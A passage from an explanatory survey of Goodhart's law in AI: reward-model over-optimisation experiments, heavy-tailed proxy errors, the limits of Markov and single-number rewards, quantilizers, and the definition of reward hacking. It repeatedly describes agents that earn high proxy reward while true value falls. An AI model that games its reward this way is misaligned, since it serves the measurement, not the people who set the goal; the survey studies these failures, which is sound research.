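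They conclude that even a good proxy may not justify much selectivity. If the proxy's overall correlation with the goal is ρ and its errors are heavy-tailed, they suggest selecting at least the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of options. With a correlation of 0.9, the foundation could narrow the field only to about the top half, and with 0.99, to the top 14 per cent. To select the top 1 per cent safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. But this rule is much too cautious in some cases. In one of their examples with a power-law goal, the rule would set the limit at about one option in 256, but selection became harmful only at about one in four million.

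*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a common way of training language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. To limit the effect of errors in the reward model, they penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's behaviour and the original model's.

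Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely if scores have a heavy tail. Suppose that, under the original model, the chance of a score above *x* is 1/*x*³. A new policy copies the original 99 per cent of the time and otherwise gives an answer that scores above 1,000. This raises the average score by about 10 or more, at a divergence of only 0.15. If the policy instead gives an answer scoring above 1,000,000 one time in 100,000, the average rises by at least as much and the divergence falls to 0.0003. Nearly all its answers are the same quality as before, so the higher score brings no real improvement.

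If the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises expected true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for answers with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. They could not search every possible answer, so answers with much higher scores may exist.

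### Errors that depend on the value

Light tails do not help much if errors are larger for some kinds of option than for others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary options, with values between −1 and 1, have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The errors average zero at every true value. Options that score above 1 have an average true value of about 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only about 0.34, because most of them are ordinary options with large positive errors. At very high thresholds the average approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because very large normal errors are so rare that most options that pass are ordinary ones with values near 1, which need the smallest errors to do so.

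El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every true value, but its tail is heaviest where the true value is most negative. As the agent selects more strictly, the expected true value of the option it chooses falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence more generally. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. If the goal and the error are jointly normal with means of zero, then among options with a proxy score above a high threshold *m*,

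expected goal ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

When the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal increases with *m*, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with the goal, a higher score can mean a lower expected goal. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the expected goal is −*m*/4. But the proxy would then be negatively correlated with the goal among ordinary options too, so the agent could discover the problem before optimising.

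Another case combines an exponentially distributed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection pushes the goal towards zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. At a threshold of 30, the expected goal is about 0.001 for one such error and 0.00004 for another with a lighter tail, compared with 1 for an option picked at random. So the weight of the tail is a poor guide to safety unless we also know how errors relate to the goal.

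Such a relationship can arise when an agent changes the people it serves. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what she has seen. The proxy underestimates this drift, but its correlation with her actual satisfaction across the candidate programs is 0.8. Out of 100,000 programs, the best one for the user achieved a satisfaction of 56,539. The program with the highest proxy score had a predicted satisfaction of 61,099 but an actual satisfaction of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider the model too simple to be compelling evidence about real systems.

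### Experiments with learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in language models. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against the proxies and checked the gold scores of those answers.

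They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves were approximately

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

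reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

where α and β depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers to choose from, and further search would reduce it. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-*n* formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

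Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Normal errors that are independent of true value cannot explain the fall in gold scores, because expected true value would then keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and apply this to lengths at which it is no longer true. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that the errors depend on true value.

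Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods also over-optimise. They used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

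Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If the agent learns from *M* comparisons, a fraction *p* of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, and the KL divergence is at most *K*, then

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

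Each comparison involves two answers, so *M* comparisons give the agent information about at most 2*M* answers. Its gain can therefore grow no faster than the largest of 2*M* normal draws, which is also how the optimizer's curse grows.

In their experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variation compared with 99.2 per cent for √(ln *M*). The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

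All three experiments used a model in place of human judges. They measure what happens when a proxy differs from that model's judgments, but they do not measure errors in the judgments themselves. For example, people may prefer answers that only appear to meet their needs.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Before choosing, the foundation replaces each estimate with the expected true value given that estimate. If it does this correctly, the adjusted figures are right on average at every level, including the figure for the chosen option, so the expected disappointment disappears.

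To make the adjustment, the foundation needs to know how much true values and errors vary. Hierarchical Bayesian methods estimate this from the whole group of options. Suppose the projects' estimates have a variance of 2, and repeated reviews of the same project show an error variance of 1. The true values then have a variance of 1, so the foundation should halve each estimate's distance from the average. In the post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician reports publishing a similar analysis with a colleague a year after Smith and Winkler.

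Repeated reviews do not reveal a mistake that all the reviewers share. If such mistakes raised the true error variance to 1.5, the true values would have a variance of 0.5, so the foundation should keep only a quarter of each estimate. If it instead halved an estimate of 4, it would expect a value of 2 but get 1 on average. A wrong assumption about the tails of the error distribution can be far worse. In the example of good and worthless projects, a foundation that assumed normal errors would be almost certain that a project scoring above 10 was good. If the errors followed a power law, the chance would be 58 per cent. Extreme errors are rare, so past results may contain too few to show which assumption is right.

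### Stopping before the maximum

Simon's satisficing agent accepts an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In the table's power-law case, an agent that accepts any project scoring above 2 gets a good one 89 per cent of the time. A threshold of 10 reduces this to 58 per cent, and a threshold of 1.2 reduces it to 63 per cent. Satisficing therefore helps only if the threshold is sound, and finding one that is again requires knowledge of the errors. How the agent picks among acceptable options also matters, because if it takes the one with the highest score, it is maximising again.

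Developers can also stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. They could see where the gold score peaked, but a developer without a gold model has to pay people to check. Aouad and colleagues suggest increasing the permitted divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would allow about 2.3 more units of divergence. This advice comes from a model with normally distributed rewards, and a small divergence gives no protection against the heavy-tailed scores that Kwa and colleagues describe.

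Capping the scores removes a heavy tail, but it can also remove real differences between options. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares, where a few huge gains and losses matter a great deal. If the program's reward is capped, all losses beyond the cap are penalised equally, however large they are.

### Sampling from the top

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, motivates the idea with the example of a program that maximises its stock-market winnings and might crash the market because nobody told it not to. A quantilizer could instead start from the trades that human traders normally make and choose randomly among the best-scoring 1 per cent.

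A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring 1 per cent of human traders' actions is at most 100 times as likely as they are to take any given action. If human traders make a disastrous trade once in a million times, the quantilizer makes it at most once in 10,000 times, however highly the trade scores. A maximiser would choose it every time if it had the highest score. When the scores are accurate, the quantilizer gives up some value. With normally distributed scores, the top 1 per cent of trades average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million averages about 4.9.

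The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If 1 per cent of human trades were dangerous and they all scored highly, every trade the quantilizer made could be dangerous. Even with a safer distribution, a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster per trade adds up to nearly 10 per cent over 1,000 independent trades.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that sampling from the highest-scoring policies may not help an agent that makes a series of decisions. If one state gives a large reward by mistake and there are many ways to reach it, most of the top policies may be different routes to that state, so a random choice among them would usually lead to the same error. The paper therefore requires the sampled policies to earn their rewards in different states. A policy that collects rewards in many states is also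 safer, because it fails completely only if the rewards in all of them are wrong.

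## What a finite reward function can express

The owner of a cleaning robot cares about clean floors, an unbroken vase, a sleeping baby and many other things, but the robot will maximise only the reward function she gives it. That function is a proxy for her true objective. How far the two must differ depends on what a reward function can express in principle and how much of her objective she can write down.

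### Three kinds of compression

A reward function can compress an objective in three ways. It produces a single number, no matter how many things the householder cares about. It may use fewer attributes than her true objective, for example by including dust but not the vase. Its description may also be short, and so carry few bits of information about what she wants.

Suppose 20 two-valued attributes describe the house, so it has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible states, and a reward function gives each state a single number. The rule "one point for every attribute that is as I like it" depends on all 20 attributes, but the householder can state it in 20 bits, one for each preferred value. A table that gives every state its own score from 0 to 255 takes about a megabyte. If she ignores ten of the attributes, the table shrinks to 1,024 entries, or 8,192 bits, which is still about 400 times as long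 as the 20-bit rule, although the table uses half as many attributes.

A compressed reward function is a proxy that depends on fewer attributes than the true objective, or carries too few bits to reproduce it. Producing a single number does not by itself lose anything. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take as their starting point, says when one number is enough. The householder's preferences must meet four conditions:

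1. She can compare any two lotteries over outcomes, even if only to say that she is indifferent.
2. Her preferences do not run in a circle.
3. If she prefers one lottery to another, she still does when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third.
4. If she ranks three outcomes as good, middling and bad, some gamble between the good and the bad one is exactly as attractive to her as the middling one.

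There is then a utility function that gives each outcome one number, and she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The outcomes can be as detailed as we like. For example, a clean house might be worth 10 with the vase intact and 1 with it broken, and a dirty house 6 with it intact and 0 with it broken. Cleaning is worth 4 if the vase survives and only 1 if it doesn't, so one number per outcome can represent how the value of cleaning depends on the vase.

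Some goals break these conditions. Suppose a taxi firm wants as much profit as possible, as long as its average safety score is at least zero. Plan A has a profit of 5 and a safety score of 0, while plan B has a profit of 8 and a safety score of −1. The firm chooses A, because B breaks the rule. Then suppose a coin flip decides whether the firm follows its chosen plan or a very cautious one with a profit of 0 and a safety score of 1. B now averages a profit of 4 and a safety score of 0, which the rule permits, while A averages a profit of only 2.5. The firm now prefers B, which violates the third condition, so no utility function can represent its goal. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. If the firm instead valued each point of safety at 4 units of profit, it would prefer A in both cases, and a single number could represent its goal.

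### One score for many qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, are much more pessimistic about single scores. They study reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designer wanted. In their model, an AI agent's work has *N* dimensions of quality. They argue that a single overall score gives the agent feedback in only one dimension, so the agent can improve in only one direction and the score controls only 1/*N* of the quality space.

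But the designer's own objective in the model is a weighted sum of all *N* qualities, which is also a single number. Suppose there are three equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the hours the agent spends on it, and the agent has three hours. One hour on each gives a total of 3, while two hours on one quality, one on another and none on the last gives about 2.4. An agent that receives only the total and maximises it will divide its time equally, as the designer wants. If it raised one quality by 0.1 and lowered another by 0.1, its score would not change, but neither would the value of the designer's objective.

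The mistake is to count the evaluator's outputs instead of its inputs. Wang and Huang measure the incompleteness of an evaluation as (*N* − *K*)/*N*, where *K* is the number of dimensions it covers. If *K* is 1 for any overall score, a score that perfectly reflects 100 qualities is 99 per cent incomplete by this measure. They also claim that a signal with *K* dimensions can carry only about *K* bits. But one number between 0 and 1,048,575 can record all 20 attributes of the house, one in each binary digit.

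A single score may slow learning, because an agent that gets 2.4 when it could have got 3 can't tell from the score which quality to improve. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit of information. Real evaluators also overlook some qualities, and Wang and Huang's model of how an agent divides its effort applies to those.

### Rewards that depend on one step at a time

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of step-by-step rewards. If the householder has a utility function over complete histories, the hypothesis holds almost trivially. As Bowling and colleagues point out, the reward for each step can be the change in the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. However, computing them may require remembering everything that has happened. With ten possibilities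 at each step, there are 10^100 histories of 100 steps.

Designers usually choose a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any such function, even in an environment with two states.

Here is a version of their example. The robot goes back and forth between the kitchen and the hall, and in each room it switches the lamp on or off. Its state records only which room it is in. The householder wants exactly one lamp on and doesn't mind which. Let *K*₁ and *K*₀ be the total discounted reward from the kitchen if the robot always switches that lamp on or off, and let *H*₁ and *H*₀ be the same for the hall. The four policies then earn

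acceptable: *K*₁ + *H*₀ and *K*₀ + *H*₁

unacceptable: *K*₁ + *H*₁ and *K*₀ + *H*₀

Each pair adds up to *K*₁ + *K*₀ + *H*₁ + *H*₀, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. If the designer makes both acceptable policies optimal, the other two become optimal as well.

This matters less if the householder needs only one acceptable policy. She can get one by rewarding the robot for switching the kitchen lamp on and the hall lamp off. But if the kitchen bulb fails, the robot will still switch the hall lamp off and leave the house dark, because she rewarded only one of the two arrangements she would accept.

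Bowling and colleagues identify a fifth condition that a Markov reward requires. A step taken now may shrink the differences in value between possible futures, but it must shrink them all by the same factor and cannot reverse them. The lamp example breaks this condition because the householder wants the hall lamp off if the kitchen lamp is on, and on if the kitchen lamp is off. The designer can solve this by expanding the state so that the robot also remembers whether the other lamp is on, and then giving it a reward of 1 whenever exactly one lamp is on.

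Risk aversion can cause the same difficulty. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of its first reward, its total is exactly 1. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average will prefer the second policy, which the agent can follow only if it remembers its first reward.

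The designer could also use several reward functions at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of reward functions can pick out that set. For the lamps, one score could count the number switched on and another the number switched off, and the householder could require both scores to be at least 1. Bowling and colleagues note that such schemes violate at least one of the conditions for using a single number.

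Tasks of this kind also occur outside specially constructed examples. Abel and colleagues generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each test. In nearly every test, some of the sets had no Markov reward function that made exactly those policies optimal. The share of sets with such a function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. When a suitable reward function exists, their algorithm finds one efficiently, but it needs a model of the environment. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

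### How many bits a safe proxy needs

These results assume that the designer can write down a reward function of any length. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the case where she can't. It considers consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer's true reward function gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The function is too complicated to state exactly, so she sends the agent a message of limited length, without knowing which environment it will face. The agent constructs a proxy from the message, learns exactly how its environment works, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The model treats the true reward function and the environment as random draws from a range of possibilities. It measures the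 proxy by its mutual information with the true reward function, which is the number of bits of information one provides about the other. If the message is *k* bits long, the mutual information is at most *k* bits.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The contemporary value is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best average true reward from an agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward function chosen with no information about the true one. A very capable robot of this kind might rearrange the world into an arbitrary pattern. They assume the primordial value is not negative, and expect it to be close to zero and far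 below the contemporary value.

They then pick a safety threshold between the two baselines and call anything below it catastrophic, in a technical sense. If an idle robot is worth 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, an average of 0.49 counts as catastrophic, whatever it would mean in practice.

The theorem also needs a measure of attainability. For each outcome, we take the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, and average this over the possible environments. Let *p* be the figure for the most attainable outcome, *v* the safety threshold, and *b* the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward behind it. If the proxy is safe, then

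bits in the proxy ≥ *D* / *p*

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *v* and one that lands heads with probability *b*:

*D* = *v* log₂(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*))

We can see why by treating the proxy as a ranking of outcomes. The agent takes the highest-ranked outcome that its environment allows. If *p* is one in 1,000, the result is spread over at least the top 1,000 places. For the agent to average 0.5, those 1,000 outcomes must average at least about 0.5. If every outcome is worth 0 or 1 and a blind choice averages 0.01, the top 1,000 must include about 500 good outcomes, compared with 10 in a random ranking. With *v* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits for each place, or 2,300 bits in total.

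### From megabytes to billions of terabytes

With the same threshold and baseline, an attainability of one in a billion gives a minimum of about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. The table shows how this minimum changes with attainability and the baseline *b*, for a threshold of 0.5.

| Attainability | *b* = 0.01 | *b* = one in a million | *b* = 10^−100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 290 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes | 21 megabytes |
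| One in a billion | 290 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes | 21 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes | 21 terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues give a far larger estimate for an AI agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. In their example, an outcome is the entire record of what the agent will observe, including requests, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

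To get this from the theorem, *D* has to be about a terabyte. With a threshold of 0.5, *b* would then have to be around 1 in 2^(16 trillion), so the estimate requires safe outcomes to be extremely rare. The length of the record does not imply such rarity. If one record in 100 were safe, a designer could pick out a safe one with about 7 bits, however many terabytes each record filled. Safe outcomes are extremely rare in one sense, because nearly every possible terabyte of data is meaningless noise. But a short rule could exclude the noise, unless the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another.

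Today's reward models are large enough to store 290 megabytes. The 6-billion-parameter model that Gao and colleagues used as their gold standard takes up 12 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. But storage size is only an upper limit on how much information about human preferences a model contains. Each comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues supplied at most 37.5 kilobytes. One person making a comparison every second would need 74 years to supply 290 megabytes, or 2.3 billion bits.

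Most of the information could instead come from the text used to train the language models that developers usually build reward models from. Much of that text is about what people want and dislike. If a trillion words each added a hundredth of a bit about human preferences, they would supply 10 billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. That hundredth is a guess, and since texts repeat one another, the real figure could be far lower. So we can't say that learned reward models fall short of the 290-megabyte minimum, but they certainly fall short of a billion terabytes. A model that passed the minimum could still be unsafe, because its information might concern the wrong outcomes.

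### Testing the premises

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, a robot that learns the householder likes a tidy kitchen with a cup on the left of the shelf cannot infer anything about whether she would like the same kitchen with the cup on the right. Real preferences are much more regular. If hers depended only on the 20 attributes of the house, a safe proxy would need at most about a million bits (131 kilobytes) to mark every state as good or bad.

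Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem. They sort outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same true reward and rewards are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same circumstances. If the robot has no water, it can't produce any version of a mopped floor. When all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same circumstances, the group is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the minimum doesn't change.

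This reply works for large obstacles but not for small details. Suppose a group contains 1,000 versions of a clean kitchen that differ only in where the last specks of dust lie, and the robot has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being able to reach each one. The chance that it can reach at least one is then about 63 per cent, so the minimum falls from 1,000 × *D* to about 1.6 × *D*. The number of bits a safe proxy needs therefore depends mainly on how the agent's uncertainty about what it can attain corresponds to what the designer values, and the theorem does not settle this.

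A related premise is that what the agent can attain is independent of what the designer values. This fails when people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves. The householder has bought a mop and fixed the vase to its shelf, which makes the outcomes she likes easier to reach and some of those she dislikes harder. If the designer knew exactly which outcomes the robot could reach, she would only have to rank those, so she needs fewer bits for a robot that works in one familiar kitchen than for one that works in every kitchen in the world.

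The theorem also applies only to an objective fixed in advance. A designer who can answer questions doesn't have to rank a billion outcomes beforehand, because the agent can find out which are attainable and ask her about those. Marklund and colleagues recommend research into this approach, and suggest that an agent could also learn from its surroundings and from feedback while it works. The designer would still have to understand the options and reply before the agent did anything irreversible.

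Finally, the agent has to be capable enough to know its environment perfectly and find the best available policy. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then freeze a system's parameters, so a deployed system isn't explicitly maximising a reward function. They leave it to later work to determine whether such a system behaves as if it were maximising one.

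### Goldilocks' Law

Their last theorem concerns agents that optimise less hard. They call it Goldilocks' Law, because it recommends neither too little optimisation nor too much. The agent starts from the policies that look best without any information, each with equal probability. It then shifts probability towards policies with a high proxy reward, and pays a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from where it started. If λ is the optimisation pressure, the probability of each policy ends up proportional to

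starting probability × e^(λ × expected proxy reward)

At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy and earns the contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can send, the agent does better with some proxy within that limit and some positive λ. The result requires only that there are finitely many policies and outcomes and that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

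The proof uses a very noisy proxy, which multiplies the true reward by a small number *k* and adds random noise. When the pressure λ is close to zero, the noise cancels on average, so the agent's true reward rises at a positive rate, equal to *k* times the variance in true value among the starting policies. For example, suppose the two starting policies are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The variance is 0.01. If *k* is 0.1, the average true reward initially rises by 0.001 per unit of λ, so a λ of 0.1 raises it from 0.5 to about 0.5001.

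A gain that small would rarely be worth having. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but it doesn't establish whether the designer's own proxy is suitable, how large the gain will be, or when to stop optimising. The penalty also becomes infinite for any policy outside the starting set, so the agent never tries anything that initially looked worse. Still, a proxy that is unsafe for a perfect optimiser may be useful to a weaker one. The theorem is consistent with experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation increased.

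### Contracts with gaps

Employers have a similar problem when they write contracts. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every possible situation. Leaving gaps is often sensible. Suppose a clause costs £50 to draft and would prevent a loss of £10,000 in a situation that has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring. The clause's expected benefit is £10, so the employer should leave it out. If she leaves out 500 such clauses for independent situations, she saves £25,000 in drafting at an expected cost of £5,000, although there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of the situations will occur.

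Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions with incomplete contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They stressed that human contracts work partly because courts and social norms supply the missing terms. A cleaner whose contract mentions only floors knows that she shouldn't throw away jewellery she finds on them, and if she did, a court probably wouldn't accept the contract's silence as an excuse. A robot that maximises a reward for clear floors doesn't have these implied terms unless someone provides them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research on AI systems that can fill gaps as people do, by working out what the surrounding norms imply.

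In Marklund and colleagues' terms, shared norms make the rewards of different outcomes dependent on one another. Someone who knows that people dislike losing their property can judge millions of outcomes without a separate instruction for each, so the designer's message can be much shorter. Norms help less in situations nobody has met before. Courts usually act after the harm and deter only agents that have something to lose.

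### Rewards for bounded agents

When an agent is bounded, the designer's true objective is not always the best reward function to give it, even if she could write it down. A reward function both defines the task and guides the agent towards it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, showed that an agent with limited planning, memory or learning ability can achieve more of the designer's objective by maximising a different reward function.

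In most of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid, and the designer's objective is the number of worms eaten. In one version, the grid has three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one of them. The bird sees the worm but can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. If the worm is too far away, no plan leads to a reward, so the bird wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus of 1 − 1/*c* for each action, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation. The bonus encourages the bird to explore systematically. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, or to one that could plan eight or more steps ahead, which was enough to find the worm from anywhere. It helped birds with planning limits between these a great deal, and in some cases the bird did at least as well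 as one that planned two steps further with the designer's reward.

In a second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as necessary, but it could see the worm only when standing on it and had no memory of where it had already looked. Two other experiments gave the bird a faulty model of its surroundings. In one, it couldn't tell apart two positions inside a dark room. With the designer's reward, it kept entering the room expecting to emerge on the other side, and kept coming out on the side it had entered from. In the other, its model did not account for a fan that blew it away from the worm. In both of these, Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for places where the bird's predictions had been poor and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. The table gives the number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

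| Experiment | Random actions | Designer's reward | Adjusted reward | Less limited or ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

With the worm hidden, the bird did far worse with the designer's reward than if it had acted at random. With the adjusted reward, it achieved about 65 per cent of what a bird with a proper memory could. In the dark-room and fan tasks, the adjusted reward brought the bird close to the best result it could get without entering the difficult area. The adjustments also carried over between these two tasks. The bird scored 78.2 in the fan task with the reward tuned for the dark room, and 89.6 in the dark room with the reward tuned for the fan.

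Sorg and colleagues designed those tasks themselves, so they also tried a standard one, in which a program learns to swing a two-jointed arm above a line in as few steps as possible. A reward for the height of the arm's tip helped the program at every level of detail in its value estimates except the coarsest.

These experiments don't solve the problem of an objective that is too complicated to state, because Sorg and colleagues had to know the true objective exactly to find each adjusted reward. They simulated the bird with many candidate rewards and counted the worms it ate. They also conjectured that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a reward that differs from the true objective, so an adjustment that suits a weak agent may not suit a stronger one. In the hidden-worm experiment, the best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the exploration bonus. These weights give the bird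 about six times as much reward for an action it last took ten steps ago as for eating a worm. This helps a bird that can't remember where it has looked, but it would give a bird with a better memory a reason to keep exploring even when it knew where the worm was.

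## What happens to the attributes a reward leaves out

A householder wants her attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned, and each clean room is worth 1 to her. She tells her robot about the attic and bedroom but forgets the kitchen, so its reward function is a proxy with one attribute missing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use a robot like this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where they call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true objective.

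Suppose each of the three rooms is worth 1 to the householder, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Forgetting the kitchen is then safe by this definition, because no set of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another set that is worth more to her. If she mentions only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although they are worth 2 to her. Wrong weights can also make a proxy hackable. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and she tells the robot to count them equally. The attic and bedroom together then score higher than the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5. If the kitchen were worth 2, equal weights would be safe.

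These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. With the kitchen forgotten, a robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen has a proxy score of 1 and is worth 2. One that cleans the attic and bedroom on 60 per cent of days, and otherwise does nothing, has a proxy score of 1.2 and is worth 1.2, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every Markov decision process, if the agent can follow any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two treats all policies as equally good. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly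 deterministic does not help. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, some non-trivial proxy that simplifies or alters the true objective is unhackable.

This result is weak because it shows only that a harmful change of policy exists. A robot that maximised the two-room proxy would have no reason to adopt the 60 per cent policy, because it would clean the attic and bedroom every day, which is worth at least 2. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition also counts harmless cases, in which a policy with a low proxy score is very valuable. For example, a policy that solves climate change might score low on a proxy for washing dishes, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy and then abandon it.

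A more useful test compares the optimised policy with the reference policy it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition of this kind from Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true objective under the reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy does. Whether the robot fails this test depends partly on its battery. It loses nothing by including the kitchen if it has enough charge to clean every room, but it will skip the kitchen every time if it can clean only two.

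### Attributes that compete for resources

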